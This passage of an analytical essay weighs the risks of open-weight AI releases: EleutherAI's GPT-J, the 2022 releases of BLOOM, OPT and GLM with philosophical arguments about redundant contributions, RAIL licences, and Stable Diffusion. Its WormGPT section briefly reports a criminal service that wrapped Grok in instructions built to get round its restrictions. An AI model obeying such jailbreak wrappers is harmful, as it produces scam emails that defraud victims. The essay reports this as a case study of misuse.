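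GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion parameters, followed in early June. Google supplied the computing power for both models through the same free programme that Leahy had used for his copy of GPT-2. According to VentureBeat, the programme lends idle chips to researchers who are expected to share their results. InfoQ (2021) reports that training GPT-J took about five weeks.

In January 2021 CoreWeave, a company that rents out graphics processors, agreed to provide the hardware for EleutherAI's full-size copy of GPT-3 without payment. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, try to make a compact version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. EleutherAI had code that could train a model of 175 billion parameters, but a worldwide chip shortage kept it from getting the machines it needed. The model it eventually trained on CoreWeave's hardware, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters.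 EleutherAI published the weights on 9 February 2022, a week after announcing the model. EleutherAI (2022) said the delay was a thank-you to its donors of computing power.

The table compares GPT-Neo and GPT-J with earlier models and with GPT-3. The scores come from EleutherAI's page for GPT-J and give the percentage of correct answers on four standard tests: supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande), choosing the most likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and using everyday physical common sense (PIQA). Curie and Davinci are two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold. OpenAI had not confirmed their sizes, but EleutherAI put them at 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

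| Model | LAMBADA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 51.2 | 59.4 | 50.9 | 70.8 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 62.2 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 73.0 |
| GPT-J-6B | 69.7 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 69.3 | 65.6 | 68.5 | 77.9 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 75 | 72 | 78 | 80 |

GPT-Neo was a modest improvement on GPT-2 overall but did worse on one of the four tests. GPT-J was a larger improvement. It roughly matched Curie, which OpenAI was charging for, but performed well below Davinci.

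GPT-NeoX-20B closed some of the remaining gap. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) ran 32 comparisons with FairSeq-13B, a model Meta had published shortly before. EleutherAI's model did better in 22, worse in four and within the margin of error in the rest. Across the seven language-task scores in the model's announcement, however, Meta's smaller model averaged 50.4% and EleutherAI's 49.3%.

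The announcement also gives results for a multiple-choice exam covering academic subjects from the humanities to the sciences. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 29.0%, Meta's model 26.8% and Davinci 33.4%. GPT-NeoX-20B improved when the testers first showed it five worked examples, but a model at this level still knew too little to teach anyone virology. The plausible misuses were those that need fluent text but little knowledge, such as spam, fake reviews, scam emails and harassment.

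### Was EleutherAI first?

In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a written statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, said that it had released three models that were each the largest open-source language model in the world at the time. She was counting GPT-Neo 2.7B, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. The claim is wrong for GPT-Neo and GPT-J. Google released T5, with 11 billion parameters, in October 2019, seventeen months before GPT-Neo, and followed it with a 13-billion-parameter multilingual successor that also came out before GPT-Neo.

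Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, make the more careful claim that each model was the largest public decoder-only English model when it appeared, and that only GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest of any type. Even this claim needs a qualification, because Megatron-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model, was already public. They leave it out on the grounds that it did much worse than far smaller models, and Black and colleagues report that they couldn't get the published code to work. PanGu-α, with 13 billion parameters, came out between GPT-Neo and GPT-J, but its developers built it for Chinese.

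Comparing EleutherAI's models only with other decoder-only models favors EleutherAI, but it makes sense for the misuses at issue here. A decoder-only model continues whatever text it is given, so a user can type the opening of an email and get the rest. Google trained T5 mainly to fill in gaps in damaged text, and users would normally train it further for each task. T5 could be very useful to people with the skill to do that. Those who just wanted paragraphs of plausible English on demand could use GPT-2, or apply to OpenAI for access to GPT-3, where the company could see every request.

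GPT-Neo and GPT-J added something that T5 hadn't supplied, and GPT-J added much more of it than GPT-Neo. But Google had given away a model of this size before EleutherAI did, with T5, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages.

GPT-J led other groups' models for about six months, until Meta published its FairSeq models in December 2021. In tests by Black and colleagues, the FairSeq model with 6.7 billion parameters came within one percentage point of GPT-J on all four tests in the table above, and the larger FairSeq-13B beat GPT-J on all four. GPT-Neo led for longer, about nine months, but was a smaller improvement over what people already had. GPT-NeoX-20B had almost no lead, since FairSeq-13B was already available and about as good for most purposes. Meta released the larger OPT models in May 2022.

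All of these gaps understate EleutherAI's effect if its example hurried Meta along.

### "The only secret was that it was possible"

EleutherAI's members expected criticism for releasing large language models, and in 2021 they published their reasons in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* In its best-known line, they claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done as soon as the GPT-3 paper appeared. They argued that the paper had shown that such a model could be built simply by making a known design much bigger, so anyone with enough money could do the same.

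The 99% figure isn't a measurement, and whether it is even roughly right depends on the kind of damage. It is plausible if the worry is a race between companies to build more powerful AI. A rival firm learned from the GPT-3 paper that spending millions on a larger model would pay off, and learned much less from a free model far smaller than GPT-3. But a scammer who wants to generate emails needs the model itself. For anyone who was never going to train a model, nearly all of the added risk comes from the weights, whether leaked or released freely.

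EleutherAI thought the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause over 99% of the damage from language models. It reasoned that these actors are well funded and would get the technology anyway, so keeping it from everyone else would achieve little.

The whole argument rests on this premise, and the post gives no evidence for it. It seems reasonable for state propaganda, but much less so for fraud or harassment, where many people (the opportunists in Commey's model) each do a moderate amount of harm.

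On propaganda, the post argues more convincingly that governments could already run troll farms cheaply. A government that already pays many writers gains little from GPT-J, but an individual with no staff gains more, and one of the documented cases below involves such a person.

### Building a model and giving it away

The post lists six projects as evidence that well-funded actors were going to copy GPT-3 anyway: Megatron-LM, Turing-NLG, Switch Transformer, PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA and Wudao 2.0. Two of them, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came before the GPT-3 paper, so they can't be copies of it. They still support EleutherAI's argument, because they show that big companies were heading in this direction with or without GPT-3.

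More importantly, almost nobody on the list released a usable English model. Nvidia and Microsoft kept their weights private. PanGu-α was public but worked in Chinese. Google released its Switch Transformer, which uses only part of its network for each word. But Black and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no public model of this kind performed as well as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters.

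Black and colleagues provide the best evidence against their own group's earlier argument. When they published GPT-NeoX-20B, they counted it as the thirteenth-largest model of the ordinary kind. Others had therefore already built larger models, but none of the twelve was available to download. The public could use only one of them, GPT-3, and only through OpenAI's servers. Black and colleagues described the normal practice in the field as training large models and writing papers about them without releasing them.

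The blog post mentions an estimate from OpenAI that its lead over people replicating its work was about six months at best. That may have been about right for private copies, but people who needed to download a model had to wait longer. Ben Cottier, who traced how GPT-3-style models spread, found no model of GPT-3's class whose weights outsiders could get before May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper.

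EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers could build such a model in their spare time, practically anyone could, but their own experience suggests otherwise. The volunteers relied on free chips from Google and 96 expensive processors from CoreWeave, and their model was still only about a ninth the size of GPT-3. A criminal group would have struggled to get the same deal, because CoreWeave wanted the weights published and Google's programme existed to support open research. This route was therefore open mainly to people who intended to give the model away.

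EleutherAI's models may still have had substitutes. Meta's release in December 2021 supports the replacement argument much more strongly than the list of private models does, because it shows that a large firm was willing to publish. But EleutherAI couldn't have known about that release when it published GPT-J in June.

### The benefit to safety research

EleutherAI's other main reason for publishing was that some safety research needs the weights. Researchers who want to know how a model stores a fact, for instance, have to look at and change its internal numbers, which they can't do through a company's website. EleutherAI thought that future dangerous systems might be scaled-up versions of GPT-3, so it made sense to study this type of model while it was still fairly harmless.

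Biderman says that hundreds of researchers have used EleutherAI's three GPT-3-style models. Black and colleagues list studies that earlier public releases had made possible, including work on how models memorise their training data and how to edit the facts they have stored. EleutherAI later built Pythia for this kind of research.

This is a good argument that the releases were worthwhile, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they changed little. If researchers without funding had no adequate substitute for GPT-J, scammers without funding probably didn't have one either. Hobbhahn and Räuker made a similar objection about the pace of AI development. A member of EleutherAI had told them that its models were too far behind the leading ones to speed up dangerous AI by much, while safety researchers badly needed access. Hobbhahn and Räuker replied that researchers who don't care about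 safety could benefit from the same access.

EleutherAI could have given the weights only to researchers who asked, as OpenAI did with the larger versions of GPT-2. But somebody would have had to decide who counted as a researcher, and people outside universities and companies would have been the most likely to be refused. EleutherAI wanted to help these people, and many of its own early members were among them.

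The blog post says that EleutherAI would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters if it had one, since nobody could know what such a system might do. Black and colleagues likewise say that their case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". Both statements conflict with how people sometimes cite EleutherAI, as if it had argued that publishing any model is safe once somebody describes how to build it.

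### How much the releases helped other developers

Cottier tried in 2022 to estimate how much time developers save when others publish their code, data or training settings. His figures for GPT-NeoX-20B concern what OpenAI's publications did, or could have done, for EleutherAI:

- If OpenAI had published the code it used to train GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished about two months sooner (90% interval: one to six months).
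- Not having a large enough dataset, or the code to prepare one, cost EleutherAI about four weeks (one to ten weeks).
- The training settings that OpenAI did disclose in its paper saved about two weeks (zero to six weeks).

The intervals are ranges that Cottier judged 90% likely to contain the right answer, not ranges calculated from a sample of projects. For the first estimate, he looked at the project's public code repository, which volunteers worked on from December 2020 until the model came out in February 2022, and judged how much of that work OpenAI's code would have replaced. Most contributors worked part-time, so the savings would be smaller for a full-time team.

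Even if these guesses are off by a factor of two, they suggest that published code and data save a group like EleutherAI weeks or months on a project that takes more than a year. People and hardware were harder to get. By the same reasoning, EleutherAI's own code and its dataset, the Pile (which Meta partly reused for OPT), could save other small groups a similar amount of time. Cottier expected published code to help many academic and independent researchers train large models.

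He thought the leading developers would gain very little. He was 90% confident that code published this late would speed up the next large models from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft or Anthropic by no more than a month. These companies already had equivalent private code, and some had trained better models by the time outsiders could download a GPT-3-class one. They were limited by computing power and skilled staff, and the weights of an older model would not give them more of either.

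Cottier thought weights were more useful for improving an existing model's performance, because many more people could try out instructions and further training. This matters more for misuse than for the race between companies, because a person who fine-tunes GPT-J on abusive posts doesn't need to advance the field.

The estimates for leading developers are one person's judgement, but the reasoning behind them is solid, and I would be surprised if they were far off.

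### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, announced that he had fine-tuned GPT-J on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racist abuse. He called the model GPT-4chan and let bots post its output on the same board. He said the bots had written about 15,000 messages in one day. Some users noticed something odd, while others argued with the bots or defended them.

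Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face. People downloaded it more than a thousand times before the site blocked access, and hundreds of researchers signed a letter condemning what he had done.

One person with no staff used bots to produce more abuse in a day than most small groups of paid writers could have. The direct harm was probably limited because he released the bots on a 4chan forum that was already full of such material, but the model could also have been used on other sites.

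GPT-J's release a year earlier made little difference to whether Kilcher could do this in June 2022. He could have fine-tuned one of Meta's FairSeq or OPT models, which were available by then in similar sizes, or used GPT-2 with clumsier results. If he had done this in the summer of 2021, his main alternatives would have been GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and the case against EleutherAI would be much stronger.

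### WormGPT and its successors

In the other well-known case, the email-security company SlashNext reported in July 2023 that someone was selling access to a chatbot called WormGPT on a criminal forum. The seller advertised it as a tool without ethical limits. SlashNext said it was built on GPT-J, which was then two years old, and supposedly trained further on material about malware. SlashNext had it write an email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice and found the result disturbingly persuasive. The seller closed the service in August, after a burst of press coverage.

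Outsiders can't easily check which model such a service runs on, and sellers have good reason to exaggerate. But if the report is right, someone built a criminal product on GPT-J when better models were easy to find, since Meta's LLaMA had leaked about four months earlier. The replacement argument tends to depend on people with bad intentions switching to the strongest model available, and this person apparently didn't.

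GPT-J may have remained useful to fraudsters after stronger models came out because it was small enough to run cheaply, had no safety training to remove, and had plenty of instructions and working code from two years of use. A fraudster who needs a passable email may not care that another model scores higher on a reasoning test.

Later services using the same name ran on newer models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two of them, which had appeared on another criminal forum in late 2024 and early 2025. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The other used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, through xAI's servers, with instructions designed to get round Grok's restrictions. Neither seller needed a model from a non-profit, and one didn't need an open model. Trend Micro, another security company, had found in 2024 that many criminal chatbots were similar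 wrappers around ordinary commercial ones.

These two services support the claim that large firms' models can replace GPT-J for writing scam emails, though the sample is small and the services that attract security researchers may not be typical. If EleutherAI had never released GPT-J, the original WormGPT's seller could probably have used LLaMA with some extra work, and the victims would have received much the same messages.

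GPT-J's continued use is therefore weak evidence of how much its release changed. People were misusing GPT-J in 2023, but good substitutes existed by then, so the misuse would probably have happened without it. Its release made the most difference between June and December 2021, and there is no well-documented case of serious misuse from those months. That is mildly reassuring at best, since few people were looking for machine-written spam or abuse in 2021.

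## BLOOM, OPT-175B and GLM-130B: three similar releases in 2022

EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters because it couldn't get the hardware to go further. Within months, three better-equipped groups released models of roughly GPT-3's size. Meta announced OPT-175B in May 2022, the BigScience workshop published BLOOM in July, and Tsinghua University in Beijing followed with GLM-130B in August. Each group could reasonably have argued that its own release added little risk because of the other two. But between the start of May and the end of August, outsiders went from having no access to weights of this size to having a choice of models.

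### The three models

The figures below come from the developers' own papers: *OPT* by Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), *BLOOM* by Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) and *GLM-130B* by Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022). The last row gives the Tsinghua team's estimates for all three models, which assume compressed weights.

| | OPT-175B | BLOOM | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 176 billion | 130 billion |
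| Languages | Mostly English | 46, plus programming languages | English and Chinese |
| Who paid for computing | Meta | The French state, through a grant of supercomputer time | Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up now called Z.AI |
| Nvidia A100 processors used in training | 992 | 384 | 768 |
| Who could get the weights | Researchers, on request | Anyone who accepted the licence | Anyone, according to the developers |
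| Gaming graphics cards needed to run it | 8 | 8 | 4 |

Meta built OPT-175B to reproduce GPT-3 and more or less succeeded. The model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of the 16 tasks that Zhang and colleagues tried, did worse on three, and gave erratic results on most of the others. It was also more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text, which the team put down to the unmoderated social media posts in its training data. Meta put the versions with up to 66 billion parameters online. It offered the largest only to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence, because it wanted people to study the model's faults before anyone built products on it.

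Approval to use OPT-175B was not automatic. Zeng and colleagues mention in a footnote that their applications had gone unapproved for months, so they had to copy the model's scores from Meta's paper. If a leading university lab couldn't get OPT-175B, then even for professional researchers it was a poor substitute for BLOOM.

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, and hundreds of them contributed to the work it published. They wanted a model that served more than just English speakers, and this made it worse in English. On the multiple-choice exam on which GPT-NeoX-20B had done badly, Zeng and colleagues measured about 32% for BLOOM, against 43.9% for GPT-3 and 44.8% for their own model, GLM-130B, after showing each model five worked examples. Guessing would score 25%. BLOOM was much better at some tasks that the other two models were hardly built to do. In tests by Le Scao and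 colleagues, it translated Swahili into English better than a smaller specialised translation model did, although its translations between Swahili and Yoruba were useless.

Of the three models, GLM-130B came closest to never being built. The Tsinghua team had the idea in December 2021 but, by its own account, could not find an organisation willing to sponsor such a large project and then give the result away. Zhipu agreed to sponsor it on 26 April 2022, and training began ten days later. The team then compressed the weights to four bits per parameter with almost no loss of quality, so GLM-130B could run on half as many gaming graphics cards as the others.

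All three models were soon outdated. In February 2023 Meta reported that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests, and after the leak people could run it on a single graphics card. Lambert still lists BLOOM and OPT among the key open models for research. GLM-130B's legacy is mainly commercial, since Z.AI still uses the GLM name for its models, including the GLM 5.2 that Hugging Face used after its break-in. No well-documented case of serious misuse involves any of the three models. This is unsurprising, because spammers had little reason to assemble eight graphics cards when much smaller models wrote passable English.

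### Why each release looks redundant

Each of the three releases was enough by itself to make GPT-3-sized weights available in 2022, and none of the groups was waiting for another. BLOOM took three and a half months to train, and BigScience was well into that work when Meta announced OPT-175B. The Tsinghua team had its sponsor about a week before the announcement. If Meta had kept OPT-175B to itself, the other two models would very probably have come out anyway. In their paper on OPT-175B, Zhang and colleagues mention that BigScience was planning to publish a very large multilingual model.

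How many of the releases would have been enough on their own depends on the outcome. If the outcome is that some outside researchers could study a model of GPT-3's size, all three count. If it is that anybody could download one, OPT-175B doesn't count, because Meta vetted applicants, but YaLM-100B does. The Russian company Yandex had published that 100-billion-parameter model, which worked in Russian and English, in June. If the outcome is a model of this size that could write in Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese, only BLOOM counts. BigScience could therefore have argued that other models would have replaced BLOOM for writing propaganda in English, but not in most of BLOOM's other languages.

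### Glover and Parfit on making no difference

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He was thinking of people such as scientists who develop chemical weapons and say that somebody else would take the job if they refused.

In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each eats one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. They later develop scruples, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, and no bandit makes a difference that any villager could notice. The villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover argues that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm, even though nobody could detect the effect of a single act.

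This argument works well against a long series of releases that each raise a risk slightly, but less well against GLM-130B. Once BLOOM was public, a second downloadable model of similar quality didn't raise the risk even slightly. For cases like this, Glover looked to side effects, such as one person's choice encouraging others. He allowed that the excuse can succeed when there are no such effects, at least for someone who judges acts only by their consequences.

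Derek Parfit, also a British philosopher, was less forgiving in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If we judge each act only by its own effects, neither shooter did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

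Parfit limits the group responsible for an outcome to the smallest set of people who would have changed it if they had all acted differently. Without this limit, Fred Astaire could be blamed along with the two gunmen, because the victim would have lived if all three had acted differently. For the outcome "outside researchers can study a GPT-3-sized model", the group includes Meta, BigScience and Tsinghua, but not a student who published a tiny language model the same summer.

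The gunmen in Parfit's example did something terrible together, whereas the three AI groups may have done something good. Parfit's argument doesn't establish whether the combined effect of the releases was good or bad. It implies only that no group can clear itself by pointing out that the others released similar models, and that the groups share the credit if the combined effect was good.

### Zero or one third

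Suppose the outcome is worth 1 if outside researchers can get the weights of a GPT-3-sized model and 0 if they can't, and that any one of the three releases is enough. With all three, the outcome is 1. Without BLOOM, it is still 1, so BLOOM's counterfactual impact is 1 − 1 = 0. The same calculation gives 0 for OPT-175B and GLM-130B. The three impacts add up to 0, even though removing all three releases would change the outcome from 1 to 0.

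The Shapley value divides the whole effect among the groups. Each group's share is the change in the outcome when it publishes, averaged over every order in which the groups could publish one after another. Three groups can publish in six orders. In each order, the first group raises the outcome from 0 to 1, and the other two add nothing. Each group goes first in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2/6, or one third.

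These shares always add up to the total effect, but they depend on which groups we include and which outcome we measure. If we include Yandex, the original three groups' shares each fall to a quarter, although those groups have done nothing differently. If we leave Yandex out and the outcome is instead that anybody can download the weights, Meta's share is 0 and the other two groups get half each.

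Counterfactual impact is the right measure for forecasting the effect of one decision. If BigScience had held BLOOM back in July 2022, very little would have changed for most English uses. The effect would not have been exactly zero, partly because GLM-130B was still a few weeks from release.

The other projects might also have fallen through. If each of the other two groups would publish with probability p, independently of the other, a release makes a difference only if neither of them publishes. The probability of that is (1 − p)², which is 1% if p is 90% and 25% if p is 50%. In March 2022, when the Tsinghua team had no sponsor, it would have been rash to assume that GLM-130B was almost certain to be released. Parfit lists ignoring small chances as a common mistake in moral arithmetic, since a 1% chance of causing a very grave harm can be reason enough not to act.

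Using the Shapley value to make a single decision can lead to a bad choice, as another of Parfit's examples shows. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own, in which case a fifth person would take your place. Your share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, which looks better than ten. But the miners would be saved without you, so if you join, the ten die and no additional miners are saved. An AI group that withheld a useful model to avoid its one-third share of a harm could make the same mistake, if the harm would happen even without its model but the benefits would not.

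Dividing responsibility afterwards is a separate question, and for that, assigning each group one third is more sensible than assigning each zero. An equal split is only a starting point, since it leaves out what each group knew and intended. The three groups could also use an equal split to divide a cost, for instance if they had agreed to pay jointly for research into detecting machine-written text.

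A government that decides whether universities and companies may publish models of this size decides for all of them at once, so it should compare a world with all three releases to a world with none. If it instead adds up the individual impact of each release, which is about zero when the other two are available, it will conclude that the rule would achieve nothing. A rule that binds only one of the three developers would have about zero effect, because the other two could still publish.

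### Half a month of progress

Cottier, who also made estimates about EleutherAI, guessed in late 2022 that OPT-175B and BLOOM would together advance language models' performance on applied tasks by half a month, with a 90% interval of zero to two months.

Cottier gave two reasons for such a low figure. Researchers could already do much of this work through commercial services such as OpenAI's, and other open models, including GLM-130B, arrived soon afterwards. His figure is therefore the effect of releasing BLOOM and OPT-175B, given that GLM-130B was also released. The effect of all three together should be at least as large, though his first reason suggests that it was still small. Nobody has measured it, but a much larger figure is hard to believe because LLaMA arrived a few months later.

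### BLOOM's licence and its imitators

Unlike Meta and Tsinghua, BigScience also published a reusable licence that lets anyone have the model but forbids certain uses. Such licences are called Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, and the idea dates from 2018. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), Contractor, McDuff and colleagues argued that developers should write legally enforceable limits on use into their licences, based on what each developer considers acceptable.

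BLOOM's version contains 13 restrictions. Among other things, users may not break the law, harass people, give medical advice or predict whether somebody will commit a crime. The restrictions cover the weights and any models derived from BLOOM, including new models trained to imitate its outputs. Anyone who passes on such a model has to pass on the restrictions too. The code has an ordinary open-source licence.

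Licences of this type spread fast. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face had 209 repositories with a RAIL licence in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024. By then they made up 24% of all model repositories that had a licence. Text-to-image models were the most common type, because the developers of Stable Diffusion had adapted BigScience's licence and people who modified their model had to keep the licence's terms. The code-writing model StarCoder also used a RAIL licence.

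Meta's Llama 2 and the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi came with restrictions that overlapped with BLOOM's but were worded differently. It is hard to say how much of this was imitation. For example, BigScience, Meta and Google all forbid harassment, but a large company's lawyers would probably have included that ban without BLOOM's example.

Use restrictions have since become somewhat less popular. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) report that 12.1% of models have such restrictions, while 61.5% have conventional open-source licences. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but published R1 a month later under the permissive MIT licence. Lambert notes that Google also switched to a permissive licence for Gemma 4, after restricting the first three generations.

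It is hard to know whether anyone has enforced BLOOM's licence, because a private letter asking someone to stop leaves no public trace. But enforcement can't have been common. McDuff and colleagues, some of whom helped invent these licences, wrote in 2025 that courts had not tested the clauses and that tools for detecting violations were "severely lacking". Software can detect that a program contains BLOOM, but it can't easily detect whether someone is using that program to harass people. The temporary workshop of volunteers and academics that made BLOOM is also badly placed to monitor thousands of users and sue violators.

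A criminal would ignore the licence anyway. The clauses are more likely to influence companies with something to lose, but those companies can also use other models. A firm that wants to sell medical advice can build on a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek whose licence doesn't mention the subject, instead of BLOOM. One developer's restrictions therefore change about as little as one developer's redundant release. Such restrictions would have much effect only if nearly all capable models carried them.

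## LAION and Stable Diffusion: the first widely used open image generator

In August 2022, a university group, two start-ups and a volunteer organisation released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. Anyone with a decent gaming PC could run it. No large firm offered a download of similar quality at the time, so a defender of the release has to argue that a substitute would have arrived soon. That claim is hard to test, because most later open image models drew on the same data, components or people.

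### LAION's captioned images

An image generator needs hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to learn from. In early 2021, only large companies had such collections. OpenAI had trained CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, on 400 million captioned pictures, and it published the model but not the data.

Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher, decided to build a public dataset with two people he had met on a chat server for AI enthusiasts. They were reacting to DALL-E, OpenAI's first image generator, announced in January 2021. *LAION Roars*, a DeepLearning.AI article based on an interview with Schuhmann, puts the cost of the largest dataset at roughly $10,000. The money came from crowdfunding, Hugging Face and Emad Mostaque, a former hedge-fund analyst who had founded Stability AI in 2020.

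*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) explains how the team built the dataset so cheaply. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for images with alt text, the short description that a website attaches to a picture for blind readers and search engines. About 300 small rented machines fetched the images, and volunteers ran some of the processing on their own computers. CLIP then turned each image and each text into a list of numbers. The team measured how closely the two lists agreed, on a scale where 1 is the closest match, and removed English pairs that scored below 0.28. This reduced 50 billion images to 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English captions. The other public English datasets listed in the paper had at most 100 million pairs.

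LAION distributes links and captions, and anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them from the original websites. The team's software tagged about 3% of the images as pornographic or otherwise unsuitable, but the team left them in and recommended the dataset for academic research only. (A later audit found links to child abuse images as well.)

The project depended on OpenAI's decision to publish CLIP, and Schuhmann and colleagues thank the company for it. Google in turn used part of an earlier LAION dataset of 400 million image-text pairs to help train Imagen, an image generator it did not release.

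### How latent diffusion works

A diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise that a program has added to a picture. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, perhaps over 50 steps, guided at each step by the user's text. Doing this for every pixel takes a great deal of computing. To reduce it, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained a separate network, called an autoencoder, to compress pictures and restore them with little visible loss. They then added and removed noise only in the compressed version, which they call the latent. In Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 786,432 numbers. Its latent is a 64 by 64 grid with four values per cell, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer.

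Training makes the average of this quantity as small as possible:

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the latent after t steps of noise, y is the text, and ε_θ is the model's prediction of ε.

Rombach and colleagues, who worked at universities in Munich and Heidelberg with German public funding, wanted people without a large company's hardware to be able to use diffusion models. On a standard set of bedroom pictures, their model performed nearly as well as a leading conventional model while using half the parameters and a quarter of the training resources. They also warned that cheaper image generation would make it easier to create deepfakes, and that deepfakes disproportionately harm women.

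### Training the model and running it at home

By early 2022 the method and the data were public, but the Munich group still needed computing power, which Stability AI donated. Robin Rombach led the work with Patrick Esser, who had moved to Runway, a start-up that makes video-editing tools.

Stability AI had a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 processors. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from the research group CompVis, training used 256 of them and took 150,000 processor-hours, or a little over three weeks with all 256 running at once. At Amazon's list price at the time, about $4 per processor-hour, this would have cost around $600,000. The figure covers one successful model and excludes salaries, failed attempts and the earlier research.

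The part of the model that generates the image has 860 million parameters, and the part that processes the text has 123 million. Together they are about a sixth the size of GPT-J. Stability AI said in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that the model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory. By the public release, the company had cut this to 6.9 gigabytes, which many gaming cards had, and generating a picture took a few seconds.

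The model's text-reading part was again OpenAI's CLIP, and CompVis says on its *Stable Diffusion* page that its code builds heavily on code OpenAI had published. OpenAI kept its own best image generator closed, but it had supplied the filter for the training data, part of the finished model and much of the starting code.

### From DALL-E 2 to the public release

The main events of 2022 fit into less than five months:

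- **April:** OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 and published a paper about it. The company kept the weights and started with a private test, as Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* describes.
- **20 July:** OpenAI began selling access to a wider group. Michigan Public (2022) reported that users got a few free images a month and could buy 115 more for $15. The service refused requests that broke its content rules and warned repeat offenders that they could lose their accounts.
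- **10 August:** Stability AI announced that about 1,000 researchers could have Stable Diffusion's weights, according to ActuIA, a French AI news site. More than 10,000 people were already testing the model through a chat server and making 1.7 million images a day.
- **About 17 August:** Someone leaked the weights on the forum 4chan, where users made fake pornographic images of celebrities. The date is the one in AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*.
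- **22 August:** Stability AI and its partners released the weights to everyone, under a licence adapted from BLOOM's that allowed commercial use.

Stability AI had already promised a public release, so the leak only gave people the model about five days early. The leak matters more as evidence that a plan to permanently restrict the weights to approved researchers, as Meta did with OPT-175B, would have failed within about a week.

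The public version included a filter meant to catch unwanted images. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the filter's settings as easy to adjust, and users could also turn the filter off. Mostaque said he had relied on several thousand developers and supporters in an online chat to judge when the model was safe to release. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2022) gave him some credit for this but pointed out that nobody would police how people used the model afterwards.

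### Was it the first?

Several groups had published image generators before, including some with large firms behind them.

| Model | Published | Developer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogView | 2021 | Tsinghua University, Alibaba and a Beijing institute | Chinese prompts, weaker images |
| DALL-E mini | 2021 | Boris Dayma, a software engineer, with volunteers | Badly distorted faces |
| ruDALL-E | November 2021 | Sber, a Russian state-controlled bank | Russian prompts, weaker images |
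| GLIDE, small version | December 2021 | OpenAI | OpenAI had removed pictures of people from the training data |
| Latent diffusion | By April 2022 | The Munich group | Small images, 256 by 256 pixels |

CogView had 4 billion parameters (Ding, Yang and colleagues, *CogView*, 2021), about four times as many as Stable Diffusion, but it was still worse. Rombach and colleagues compared it with their own text-to-image model from 2021, a latent diffusion model, using FID, which measures how far a large set of generated pictures differs statistically from real ones. Lower scores are better. CogView scored 27.1 and the latent diffusion model scored 12.6. The full version of GLIDE, which OpenAI did not publish, scored 12.2.

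DALL-E mini was free and very popular in the summer of 2022, but Hyperallergic's *An AI Image Generator Is Going Viral, With Horrific Results* called its pictures "the stuff of nightmares". People enjoyed the pictures because they were bad, and nobody could have used them to deceive or blackmail anyone.

Stable Diffusion's closest predecessor was the Munich group's own earlier model, which also used a LAION dataset. Stable Diffusion produced pictures with four times as many pixels, and its developers trained it further on images that a program had selected as attractive. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (August 2022) described it as a real competitor to DALL-E 2 and better than other services that allowed pictures of celebrities. But according to its model card, it could not write legible text and might not draw faces properly.

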